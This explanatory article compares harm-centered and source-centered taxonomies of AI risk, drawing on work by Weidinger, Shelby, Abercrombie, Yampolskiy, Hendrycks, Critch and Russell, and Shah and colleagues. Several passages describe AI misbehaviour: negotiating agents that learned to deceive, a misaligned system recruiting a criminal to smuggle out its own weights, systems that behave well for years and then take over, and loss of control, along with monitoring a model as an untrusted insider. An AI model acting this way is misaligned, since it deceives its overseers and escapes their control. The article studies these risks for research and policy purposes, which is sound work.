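# Sorting AI Risks by Harm or by Source

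## What it means to sort AI risks by harm or by source

Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up dozens of lists of the many ways artificial intelligence can hurt people. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 of these lists, all but five of which appeared after 2020, and counts 1,725 entries in them. The entries range from narrow risks, such as a chatbot giving away private data, to broad ones, such as the loss of human control over powerful machines.

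A list of 1,725 ungrouped entries is too long to work with, so the compilers group them, mostly in one of two ways. A harm-centered taxonomy (a taxonomy is a classification with named categories) sorts risks by who gets hurt and how, under headings like discrimination, loss of privacy and lost jobs. A source-centered taxonomy sorts them by where the danger comes from, such as a criminal, a machine that works against its makers, an honest error, or a market in which everybody feels obliged to hurry.

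### From source to harm

Risk managers in factories and banks already have terms for this distinction. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), an international standard for organisations of any kind, defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". An event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is an outcome of that event that affects someone's objectives, for better or worse. Harm is a bad consequence, meaning damage to a person, a group, an institution, society or the environment.

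A hazard comes between the source and the harm. It is a state or event that can lead to harm but is not yet harm. For example, a model may have leaked private data that no one has yet used against the people it describes. The full chain runs from source to hazard to event to harm.

In one case, a fraudster has a chatbot write a letter in the style of a pensioner's bank, and the letter deceives the pensioner into transferring his savings. The fraudster is the source, the letter is the hazard, the bank transfer is the event and the empty account is the harm. In another case, the pensioner asks a chatbot a question about tax, acts on its confident but false answer, and loses the same sum. Sorting by harm groups these cases together because a person lost his savings in both, while sorting by source separates them because one loss came from a crime and the other from an error.

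The same source can also lead to different harms. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon is misusing it just as the fraudster did, but the harm is mass death rather than financial loss. The relationship between sources and harms is therefore many-to-many. ISO's definition of an event includes a note that an event can have several causes and several consequences.

ISO also notes that an event can itself be a risk source, which makes it harder to keep the categories separate. If losing his savings makes the pensioner ill, the loss is a harm in one chain and a source in the next. Where the chain begins is also partly a choice. One investigator stops at the fraudster, another goes back to the company that released the chatbot without a filter, and a third asks why the company was in a hurry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most discussion of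 AI risk stops too early, at the last link before the harm.

Writers don't all use the terms in the chain the same way. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) treats a hazard as a risk source whose potential consequences relate to harm, while writers on AI tend to place hazards one step later in the chain. The glossary also defines harm as physical or psychological injury or damage, and separately defines "damage" as the loss of something desirable. On a strict reading, the pensioner has suffered damage but not harm. Writers on AI usually use "harm" more broadly. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, includes economic harm among its types of harm and counts organisations, societies and the environment among the possible victims.

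Suppose the bank notices the odd transfer and blocks it before it does any harm. The OECD reserves the term "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, and calls potentially harmful events "AI hazards". By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Two offices using these different definitions will report different numbers of incidents for the same year, even if neither makes an error.

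With advanced AI, it can be hard to say what the hazard is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to the newest AI systems, uses the example of goal misspecification, where designers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Safety engineers already regard this as a hazard. The paper describes current practice as inconsistent about whether misspecification is a hazard in itself or only when the system is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming against people.

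### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk

The main source-centered terms turn on whether anybody meant the harm, and if so, who.

- *Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.
- *Misalignment* means that an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended.
- A *mistake* means that an AI system causes harm without any actor, human or AI, knowing that it would.
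- *Structural risk* is harm that arises from the interaction of many actors, where correcting any one of them would not prevent it.

These four come, with small changes, from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by researchers at Google DeepMind for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. One change is that the definition of misuse above includes a developer who deliberately builds a tool for fraudsters. The paper's definition has no obvious place for such a developer, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent.

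Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense in their definition of misalignment. They call a system misaligned when it produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. Their example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it.

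The false tax advice could be either a mistake or misalignment. If the law changed last week and the chatbot has not been updated, the advice is a mistake. If a probe would show that the model internally registers the answer as wrong, and the model gives it anyway because training rewarded confident answers, the same advice is misalignment. The pensioner sees the same words in both cases, and neither he nor his lawyer could tell which it was without access to the model's internals.

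The broad sense of knowing also makes misalignment a bigger category than the word suggests. Shah and colleagues include software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups, if part of the model changes its evaluation based on the applicant's group. Most people would call that discrimination, and it would appear under that heading in a list sorted by harm.

Mistakes and structural risks differ mainly in timescale. For Shah and colleagues, a mistake comes from a run of outputs short enough that society stays roughly the same while it happens. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural causes build up over a long period, in which people could in principle have stepped in. Under the same pressure on costs, every bank in a country might replace its counter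 staff with chatbots, and a pensioner with nobody left to ask might then lose his money through a misunderstanding that any clerk would have cleared up. A single bank could not have prevented this by keeping its counters open, because it would have lost customers to cheaper rivals and closed the counters a year later.

Older texts use "accidents" where newer ones distinguish misalignment from mistakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the word for any harm from an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, which covers both. Another drawback came up in a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). Some readers take "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame. Rohin Shah replied that the reverse is closer to the truth for products, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents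 and blame Boeing. Because readers disagree about whether "accident" implies blame, using it as a category name will cause confusion, and "mistake", in the narrow sense above, causes somewhat less.

### What a classification is for

People want at least four things from a list of risks.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts risks by harm. One of its stated purposes is to identify risks before they cause damage, and it marks each risk as already observed or only anticipated. An engineer can use such a list to check whether each heading applies to her product.

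They also want to count. An insurer needs to know how often chatbots cost people money, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions insurance among the uses of incident records, along with preventing repeats of past harms and checking whether safety measures work. Counts are misleading when one name covers different things. Slattery and colleagues point to "privacy", which can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data or that a government watches its citizens. A total for "privacy risks" that combines the two doesn't show how common either one is.

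A list can help to assign responsibility too. "Lost savings" does not tell a court whether to pursue a fraudster or a software company.

People also want to choose safety measures, and a wrong guess about the source of a risk can lead them to choose one that does harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what its user wants will also do it for a user who wants something terrible. They think this conflict between alignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle, and their claim about current techniques rests on argument rather than measured rates of harm. If they are even partly right, anyone who wants to make a model safer has to specify which risk they want to reduce.

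How good a classification is depends on how well it serves these purposes, and two standards come up constantly. Categories are mutually exclusive when no item belongs in more than one of them. They are exhaustive when every item belongs in at least one. The counter needs the first, since an incident that sits under two headings shows up twice in the sum. The engineer looking for dangers needs the second, and overlap hardly bothers her, because meeting the same danger twice costs a few minutes and missing it could cost far more. (Any list becomes exhaustive if its compiler adds a heading called "other". This helps nobody find anything.)

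In practice the two standards conflict. Slattery and colleagues observed that many of the lists they collected aim for full coverage and let categories overlap, while others stay short and leave risks out. Some of the most prominent schemes do not claim to meet either standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks under misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warns that these headings are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Shah and colleagues go further and say that their four areas are not a categorization at all, since a risk can fall under more than one. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This case involves both misuse and misalignment, and they would start with the measures against both.

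A good classification should also lead two people who label the same case separately to the same label. It should include a stated way to revise its categories, which Slattery and colleagues found in few of the lists they reviewed. Its headings should all answer the same question, but even some well-known lists don't meet this standard. Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms would put the pensioner's scam under "Malicious Uses" and his bad advice under "Misinformation Harms", which separates two identical losses by their source.

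### Who made the two kinds of list, and where they disagree

The two ways of sorting roughly correspond to two research communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harms from AI, and the safety papers mostly on anticipating risks from future AI capabilities. Accordingly, the first group tends to start from the victim and the second from the machine or the person misusing it. By the study's measure, 95.4% of the papers do not engage substantively with the other field. However, a language model did most of the scoring, and a paper could mention the other field in passing and still count as disengaged (about a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention it at least once). The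 communities also share some concerns, including malicious use, and the division does not always follow institutional lines. The same company produced both Weidinger's harm-centered list and Shah's source-centered one, four years apart.

Defenders of the two principles part on four questions.

1. What does each way of sorting leave out? A list of injuries can miss a danger that has not injured anybody yet. A list of culprits and causes can lose sight of who pays for them.
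2. Can the two be crossed in a single table, with sources down the side and harms along the top, so that each case falls into one cell? The pensioner's scam fits easily. A case with three sources and a string of consequences may not.
3. Do people apply the categories consistently? It looks easier to agree that a man lost his savings than to agree on what a fraudster intended or a model "knew", though people also disagree about what counts as a loss.
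4. Which way of sorting better guides prevention and law? A filter that stops fraudulent letters does nothing about false tax advice, which speaks for sources. But a court that has to compensate the pensioner needs to know what he lost.

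## The case for sorting by who is harmed and how

Someone who sorts by harm first identifies who was hurt, then looks for the cause. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as "the adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They see these experiences as the product of technical parts and social power acting together, so inspecting the machine alone will not reveal all of them. For example, a speech recogniser that performs poorly on one dialect does little damage in a video game but a lot in a benefits office.

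### DeepMind's six areas and 21 risks

The list by Weidinger and colleagues covers only language models. The team, mostly from DeepMind, worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and illustrated most of the risks with invented exchanges. In one, a user complains of a sudden headache, nausea and double vision, and the chatbot replies that he is probably just hungover. Those are symptoms of an aneurysm, which needs emergency care.

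The team called a risk "observed" if it was already well documented, and "anticipated" if more analysis was needed to establish how likely it was.

| Risk area (2021) | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information Hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
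| Misinformation Harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious Uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Stereotypes through an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-seeming systems; exploiting users' trust |
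| Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms | Environmental costs; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative work |

The team classed 11 risks as observed and ten as anticipated. The observed risks included every risk under discrimination and misinformation but none of the malicious uses.

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) kept the six areas and the total of 21 risks but made many changes within them. It replaced "Toxicity" with "Hate speech" in the name of the first area and renamed the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". It merged leaking private data and leaking other secrets into one risk, and inferring private data and inferring other secrets into another. It moved the risk of leading users to unethical acts into the entry on bad medical and legal advice. Manipulation by a human-seeming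 chatbot, which had shared an entry with coaxing private details out of users, got its own entry.

Disinformation moved from "anticipated" in the 2021 version to "observed" in the 2022 version, based partly on the case of a college student who had used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write convincing fake news. But the 2021 version had already included this case, adding that the student's post reached first place on the news site Hacker News and that few readers noticed a machine had written it. The label therefore depends partly on how much evidence the team required, not only on what had happened. Both versions also came out before ChatGPT, so their labels don't describe the present. For instance, fraud and scams were still labeled "anticipated" in 2022.

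### Five types of harm from 172 texts

Weidinger's team began with workshops in which researchers tried to foresee problems, then read widely to fill the gaps. Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a scoping review, a survey that maps a field, to find out how computing researchers already described harm. They found 85 papers, excluding duplicates, through a keyword search of an index of computing literature. They found another 125 texts by following up citations and searching the output of professional and non-governmental organisations. They dropped 38 that did not fit their criteria or had no full text, which left 172.

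Two researchers then read the texts independently, noted each definition or description of harm, and created a code for each new kind. They merged synonyms (for example, "physical harm" and "physical injury" became one code) and clustered the codes by theme. If one term for a cluster dominated the literature, they used it as the cluster's name. After three rounds, they had five types of harm.

- *Representational harms* occur when a system reflects and reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups. For example, a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned images of Black women.
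- *Allocative harms* occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, as when a recruitment tool ranks men's résumés above those of other applicants.
- *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a system works worse for some people along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender or race.
- *Interpersonal harms* occur when technology damages relations between people or communities.
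- *Social system harms* occur when algorithmic systems make society as a whole more unequal or less stable.

The first three already had fairly settled meanings in research on responsible machine learning, and the team kept them. The team developed the other two during the clustering, from material on subjects such as technology-facilitated violence and harmful information. About 80% of the articles described more than one type of harm.

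The pensioner who lost his savings doesn't clearly fit anywhere on this list. "Economic loss" is one kind of allocative harm, but the allocative heading concerns unfair distribution between groups, and a fraud against a comfortable retired man doesn't really belong there. "Interpersonal" might suit the fraud better, though hardly the false tax advice. The list was drawn from a literature about inequality, so it describes inequality best. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric worldviews and that, by concentrating on scholarship, they left out the work of community advocates. They also warn that a structured list can hinder the imagination of the people who rely on it.

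### A list for the public and a list for a company

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for a wider readership, including journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens. They started from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues drawn from news stories, research and legal documents. A working group of more than 25 volunteers consulted human rights charters, asked outside experts for comments, and revised the categories after trying them on real incidents.

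The result has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. The types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

Abercrombie and colleagues left causes out on purpose. They argue that a wide range of people can understand and use a list of harms, and that such a list doesn't depend on any one technology or context. Their definition of financial harm covers "use or misuse" of a system. The scam against the pensioner and the bad tax advice he received therefore go under the same heading, without anyone having to establish intent.

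Whoever labels an incident also marks each harm as "actual" or "potential". A harm is actual if the published sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. "Actual" therefore describes one harm in one incident, unlike Weidinger's label "observed", which describes a kind of risk across the whole field.

The list is meant for the public, but when the paper came out, nobody outside the working group had tested it. The evidence that it was usable came from the people who had built it, who had compared their own labels over several rounds.

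Companies that build AI systems also sort by harm. In *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists five dimensions it uses to examine possible effects: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each one, the company considers how likely the effect is, whom it would reach, how long it would last, how much the technology contributes and whether anything can feasibly reduce it. *Building safeguards for Claude* calls this the company's "Unified Harm Framework" and describes it as one of two mechanisms that guide Anthropic's usage policy.

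Anthropic's first example is Claude's ability to operate a computer. Staff considered how the model might help with fraud in banking software and with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in communication tools, then designed stricter enforcement thresholds. The example starts with kinds of software and moves to the abuse each could allow, without naming any of the five dimensions. In a second example, Anthropic says that thinking about individual and societal impacts helped it decide where to focus training, and it reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure is self-reported and can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting harms this way.

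Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate December 2025 framework for the worst cases. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These categories mostly describe what a model or its user might do, without specifying who would be harmed. Anthropic therefore sorts everyday harms by their effects, but catastrophic dangers largely by their sources.

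### Why begin with the harm

The simplest argument is that people often learn of a harm before its cause, and sometimes they never learn the cause. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that deep neural networks remain opaque, and that companies have little incentive to report problems that could bring lawsuits or bad publicity.

Weidinger and colleagues give an example from privacy. A chatbot may reveal a private fact about someone because the fact was in its training data, or because it correctly inferred the fact from patterns in other people's data. The person suffers a similar violation either way, although the causes are different. An investigator who sorts by harm can record a loss of privacy immediately, while one who sorts by source has to guess or wait for a technical inquiry.

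AI products can also work better for some groups than for others. Weidinger and colleagues cite research that found speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft worked less well for African American English speakers than for White American English speakers. An outsider can measure such a gap by giving each product comparable recordings from both groups, without knowing how its maker trained it.

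Some harms are hard to see, though, and finding them also takes research. Weidinger and colleagues note that people who speak a dialect may switch to standard language to get better results from a machine, and so never report that it worked badly for them. Some stereotypes show up only across many outputs. A single fantasy story with a male villain is not evidence of a stereotype, but hundreds by the same program with no female villain are.

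A second argument, from Shelby and colleagues, is that lists organised around system failures help engineers examine a particular technology but often do little to help them anticipate who or what it will harm. The people affected can supply some of that knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues observe that stereotypes change over time and from place to place, so no research team can know all of them. Caste, for instance, shapes discrimination in India but not everywhere, so an engineer elsewhere may not think to test for it.

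Victims can also report harm if they have suitable words for it. When Abercrombie and colleagues wrote, planned laws in Brazil, Canada and the European Union included a right for citizens to complain about high-risk AI systems, and the team hoped that governments would use its categories in complaint forms. The pensioner could tick "financial loss" on such a form, but he couldn't sensibly choose between "misalignment" and "mistake". So far, this argument rests more on what victims could do with harm lists than on what they have done. Experts and volunteers compiled the lists discussed here, and Shelby's team worked from publications.

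Harm lists also include damage that nobody intended. Weidinger and colleagues argue that discrimination often results when a language model accurately reproduces the patterns in human writing, as it was trained to do, because that writing contains prejudice. In one of their invented exchanges, a user asks what a family is, and the chatbot answers that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. The answer excludes single parents, gay couples and many others, even though nobody acted maliciously and the chatbot did not malfunction.

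Safety measures can also do unintended harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite studies in which tools for detecting toxic language wrongly flagged the speech of marginalised groups more often than that of others. A company that installs such a filter may reduce insults but also silence some of the people the insults target.

Sorting by source also covers risks that don't require a villain, such as mistakes and structural risks, which weakens this argument. But sorting by harm still has a practical advantage. To file the prejudiced model under a source, an engineer must first recognise that accurate imitation is a source of danger. If she works through a list of possible victims instead, she will consider discrimination whether or not she has worked out how the model could cause it.

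Finally, harm categories allow comparison between technologies. Shelby and colleagues cite systems that wrongly denied people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages. The person refused loses the same thing whether a simple scoring formula or a neural network made the decision, so a category based on the loss can include both cases. Harm categories also help people who compile lists of harms to compare them. When Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine types with eight other schemes, five of the eight, by their own count, did not cover damage to reputation.

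Broad categories are less useful for assessing a single product. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls the lists by Weidinger's and Shelby's teams "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for individual risk assessments. For example, false information may be a serious risk when a user asks about politics and a minor one when he wants help with a novel. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 list, also write in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that turning foresight about harms into rigorous benchmarks "is not straightforward".

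### Sources inside the lists of harms

The clearest objection to Weidinger's scheme is that some of its headings don't name harms. "Malicious Uses" is a source, since it covers people who intentionally use a language model to do damage. "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" describes a setting, a conversation between a person and a machine. The 2021 overview also has one line for the "mechanism" and another for the "types of harm" in every area, so it includes a rough list of sources as well as the list of harms.

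Sorting by source can put the same harm in several categories. A loss of privacy belongs under "Information Hazards" if the model leaks personal data, under "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" if a user confides too much in a friendly chatbot, and under "Malicious Uses" if a government uses the model for surveillance. Stereotypes about women appear under discrimination when they occur in ordinary text, and under human-computer interaction when a company gives its obedient assistant a woman's name.

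False information is the clearest example of the problem. Weidinger and colleagues put disinformation, which they define as false information "created with the intent to mislead", under "Malicious Uses". They put misinformation, which is false "without explicit intent to mislead", under "Misinformation Harms".

Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that polling stations close at six, when they close at ten, and she stays home because she can't get there by six. This is misinformation if she asked the chatbot and it made a mistake, but disinformation if a campaigner used it to send her the false time to keep her from voting. She loses her vote to the same false statement either way, but the scheme separates the two cases by intention, as it does the pensioner's two losses.

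The 2022 version specifies that the user's intention is what matters, describing misinformation as arising "without malicious intent of the user". That settles the campaigner's case but not how to classify deception that comes from the software. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI agents, trained to negotiate with each other in ordinary language, learned to deceive although nobody had designed them to. The paper discusses this result under human-computer interaction, as a sign that chatbots might learn to exploit people's biases.

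The best-developed list of harms for language models can place a false statement in any of three areas, depending on whether nobody meant to deceive, a person did, or the software had learned to. Source-centered lists separate mistakes, misuse and misalignment in nearly the same way, so this list also sorts false statements by source.

This mixing is largely avoidable. Under Abercrombie's headings, fraud would count as financial harm, disinformation as political harm and illegitimate surveillance as harm to civil liberties. Malicious code would be sorted by the damage it caused, perhaps as financial or physical harm. But Abercrombie's nine types are inconsistent in places. The political heading includes "manipulation of political beliefs", which is an act that can cause harm rather than a harm itself. The definition of "Societal and Cultural" includes damage to economies, although another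 heading has "Economic" in its name.

Defenders can reply that these lists are meant to help people find risks, and that their makers never promised exclusive categories. Weidinger and colleagues present their taxonomy as a starting point for discussion and for work on safeguards. Shelby and colleagues say there may be gray areas within and between their types of harm, and they encourage readers to consider several dimensions of harm together. Abercrombie and colleagues state that their specific harms are not mutually exclusive, and they let annotators assign as many as they find in an incident.

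The reply is a good one when the goal is to find risks. An engineer who has checked her product for bias, privacy leaks and wrong answers may still not have thought about people who would use it for fraud or censorship. A heading that reminds her of them is useful even if it strictly belongs on another kind of list. The 2022 version does claim to be "comprehensive", but only for risks from operating the language models of the time.

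The reply works less well when people need to count harms. Abercrombie and colleagues want their categories to support databases that track violations and help regulators set priorities. In such a database, Weidinger's headings would cause a worse problem than double counting. An official who measured the harm done by false information by adding up only the "Misinformation Harms" would leave out all the false information that people spread deliberately.

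## The case for sorting by where the danger comes from

People who sort by source separate those two kinds of false information because they need different remedies. A voter can lose their vote whether a campaigner lies about when the polls close or a chatbot gets the time wrong, but prosecuting the campaigner won't correct the chatbot. Schemes that sort by source developed over about ten years, often because someone found a danger that didn't fit the existing categories.

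### Yampolskiy's eight paths

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, distinguished eight paths by which an AI system can become dangerous. Each path combines a time, either before or after deployment (the system's release into use), with one of four causes: someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, interference from the system's surroundings, or a change the system makes to itself.

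| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot to kill; a tester sabotages the code | A hacker reverses a system's goal; a user orders it to break the law |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Environment | Astronomers receive an alien signal that contains a hostile AI | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
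| Independently | A system that improves itself acquires goals of its own | A system behaves well for years, then takes over |

The fraud against the pensioner belongs under "on purpose, after deployment", since the fraudster gave criminal instructions to a chatbot already on the market. The false tax advice is a mistake, but it is harder to tell whether the cause arose before or after deployment. The designers may have built in the fault, or the law may have changed after the release.

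Yampolskiy concedes that problems can enter at both stages, and that for self-improving systems the line between them is "very blurry". Most of his examples would fit several categories, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur.

Yampolskiy thought deliberate malice was the most important of the eight sources, because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault on purpose. Most safety research at the time dealt with bad design. Sceptics could dismiss design faults as side effects that might never appear, but they couldn't say the same about a machine somebody had built to be dangerous.

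Slattery and colleagues chose this scheme as the starting point for their own classification of causes because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and defined its categories well enough to use.

### Adding competition to the list

By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into two groups, misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both terms direct attention to a single agent. A policymaker who thinks about misuse tries to change a criminal's motives or take away his tools. If she thinks about accidents, she tries to make an engineer more careful or more competent. Either way, she assumes that changing one party's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger.

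Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations, preventing the event that sets off a harm would hardly change the danger. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing such risks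 also requires changing the incentives, which countries often do through regulation and liability law.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave competition its own heading in a list of four sources.

- *Malicious use* means that people intentionally use AI to cause widespread harm.
- An *AI race* means that competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control to them, although this is in nobody's interest.
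- *Organizational risks* are accidents that arise from complex systems and the organisations that run them, as at Chernobyl.
- *Rogue AIs* are systems that people fail to control because the systems are more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues match these to intentional, environmental or structural, accidental and internal causes, and cite Yampolskiy for the division. They leave out his distinction between dangers that arise before and after deployment, and use his "environment" category for pressure from rivals instead of cosmic rays and alien signals.

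They call the four sources "proximate causes", meaning the causes closest to the harm, but not all of them fit that definition. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, its model leaks, and a criminal uses it. The crime is the proximate cause and the race comes two steps earlier, so this one disaster could go under three of the four headings.

### Five questions about who is accountable

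Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, found a gap in Yampolskiy's scheme, which assumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. When several systems with different makers and purposes interact, there may be no shared intention. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for which nobody in particular was responsible, trading algorithms from many companies triggered one another and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes.

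To avoid gaps of this kind, Critch and Russell borrowed fault tree analysis from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the disaster she wants to avoid and divides the possible cases with yes-or-no questions. Every question has an answer, so every case falls into some category. Their tree covers harm on the scale of a whole society and has five questions. A "yes" leads to the next question, and a "no" ends the search.

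| Question | Type of risk if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
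| Are they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if "yes", state weaponization) |

In one of their invented cases, a company called X-corp uses an automated system to test changes to its product and find the ones that attract more users. The system learns that X-corp grows faster when its users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is properly checking whether the product benefits its users, but the strategy is profitable and changing it never seems convenient. Outside auditors find no fault because they can't make sense of the testing system.

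X-corp is one identifiable group, so the answer to the first question is "yes". It wants a rapidly growing number of people to depend on its tools, so it presumably expects a major impact. It also expects a substantial risk, if the employees' complaints count as the company's knowledge. Its aim is to make money, not to harm anyone, so the case falls under "willful indifference".

Without the complaints, the case would probably have ended one step earlier, at "worse than expected". Critch and Russell put a very similar story in that category. An email assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes its users nervous about offending people, so it learns to make them nervous, and it takes years for everyone to notice. In both stories, software damages people's relationships because doing so improves a number the company tracks.

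The remedies differ, though. The makers of the email assistant later wish they had asked users how they felt, as well as measuring how often they used the product. X-corp hears the warning and carries on. For companies that ignore warnings, Critch and Russell recommend binding industry norms, continual outside examination and AI systems that an auditor can understand.

One weakness of the tree is that its questions are mostly about the people who create a technology, rather than the people who use it. Suppose thousands of fraudsters use one company's chatbot to rob pensioners. The company is a single group, it expects a major impact, it knows fraud is a serious risk, and it doesn't want anyone to get hurt. The tree would label this "willful indifference" even if the company had done everything it could to keep fraudsters out. Critch and Russell put criminals who convert a delivery drone to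 carry explosives under "criminal weaponization", so they seem to count a person who modifies a technology among its creators. That wouldn't cover the fraudsters, who use the chatbot without modifying it.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers ways everyone might die, points out that the tree also does not record whether humans help cause the catastrophe, or how many do. A lone attacker and a large cult would both come under "criminal weaponization", although the police might be much more likely to notice the cult.

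### Grouping dangers by what would stop them

Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because they wanted to group dangers that similar measures would reduce. They therefore sort by abstract features, such as which actor (if any) has bad intentions, rather than by domains such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

A cyberattack shows why the source of a danger matters to a developer. If the attacker is a human hacker, the developer has to keep him away from the model's dangerous abilities. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, give sensitive functions only to vetted customers and guard the weights against theft. These measures aren't aimed at a misaligned AI system that carries out its own attack, because that attacker is already inside the developer's systems. Shah and colleagues propose two defences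 against it. The developer first tries to train a better model by improving human oversight of its work. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does.

Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering can address much of the risk. A developer can test thoroughly, release a system in stages, keep it out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, or install a shield that checks each action before the system takes it. Engineers used a shield, among other precautions, when they let an AI system manage data-centre cooling.

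A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, but it can also give a criminal more help. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs, by examining the model alone. For the other three sources, they have to examine the setting in which people use the model.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they judge them much less likely to cause severe harm, since existing precautions already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. They allow for exceptions in military uses and in research where an AI system invents something terrible without realising it.

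They leave out structural risks because they consider them a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. This reason is more of a problem for the scheme, which is meant to group dangers with similar remedies. The other three headings do this, but the remedies for structural risks may have little in common.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, uses three categories.

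- *Malicious use* covers criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- *Malfunctions* cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- *Systemic risks* cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

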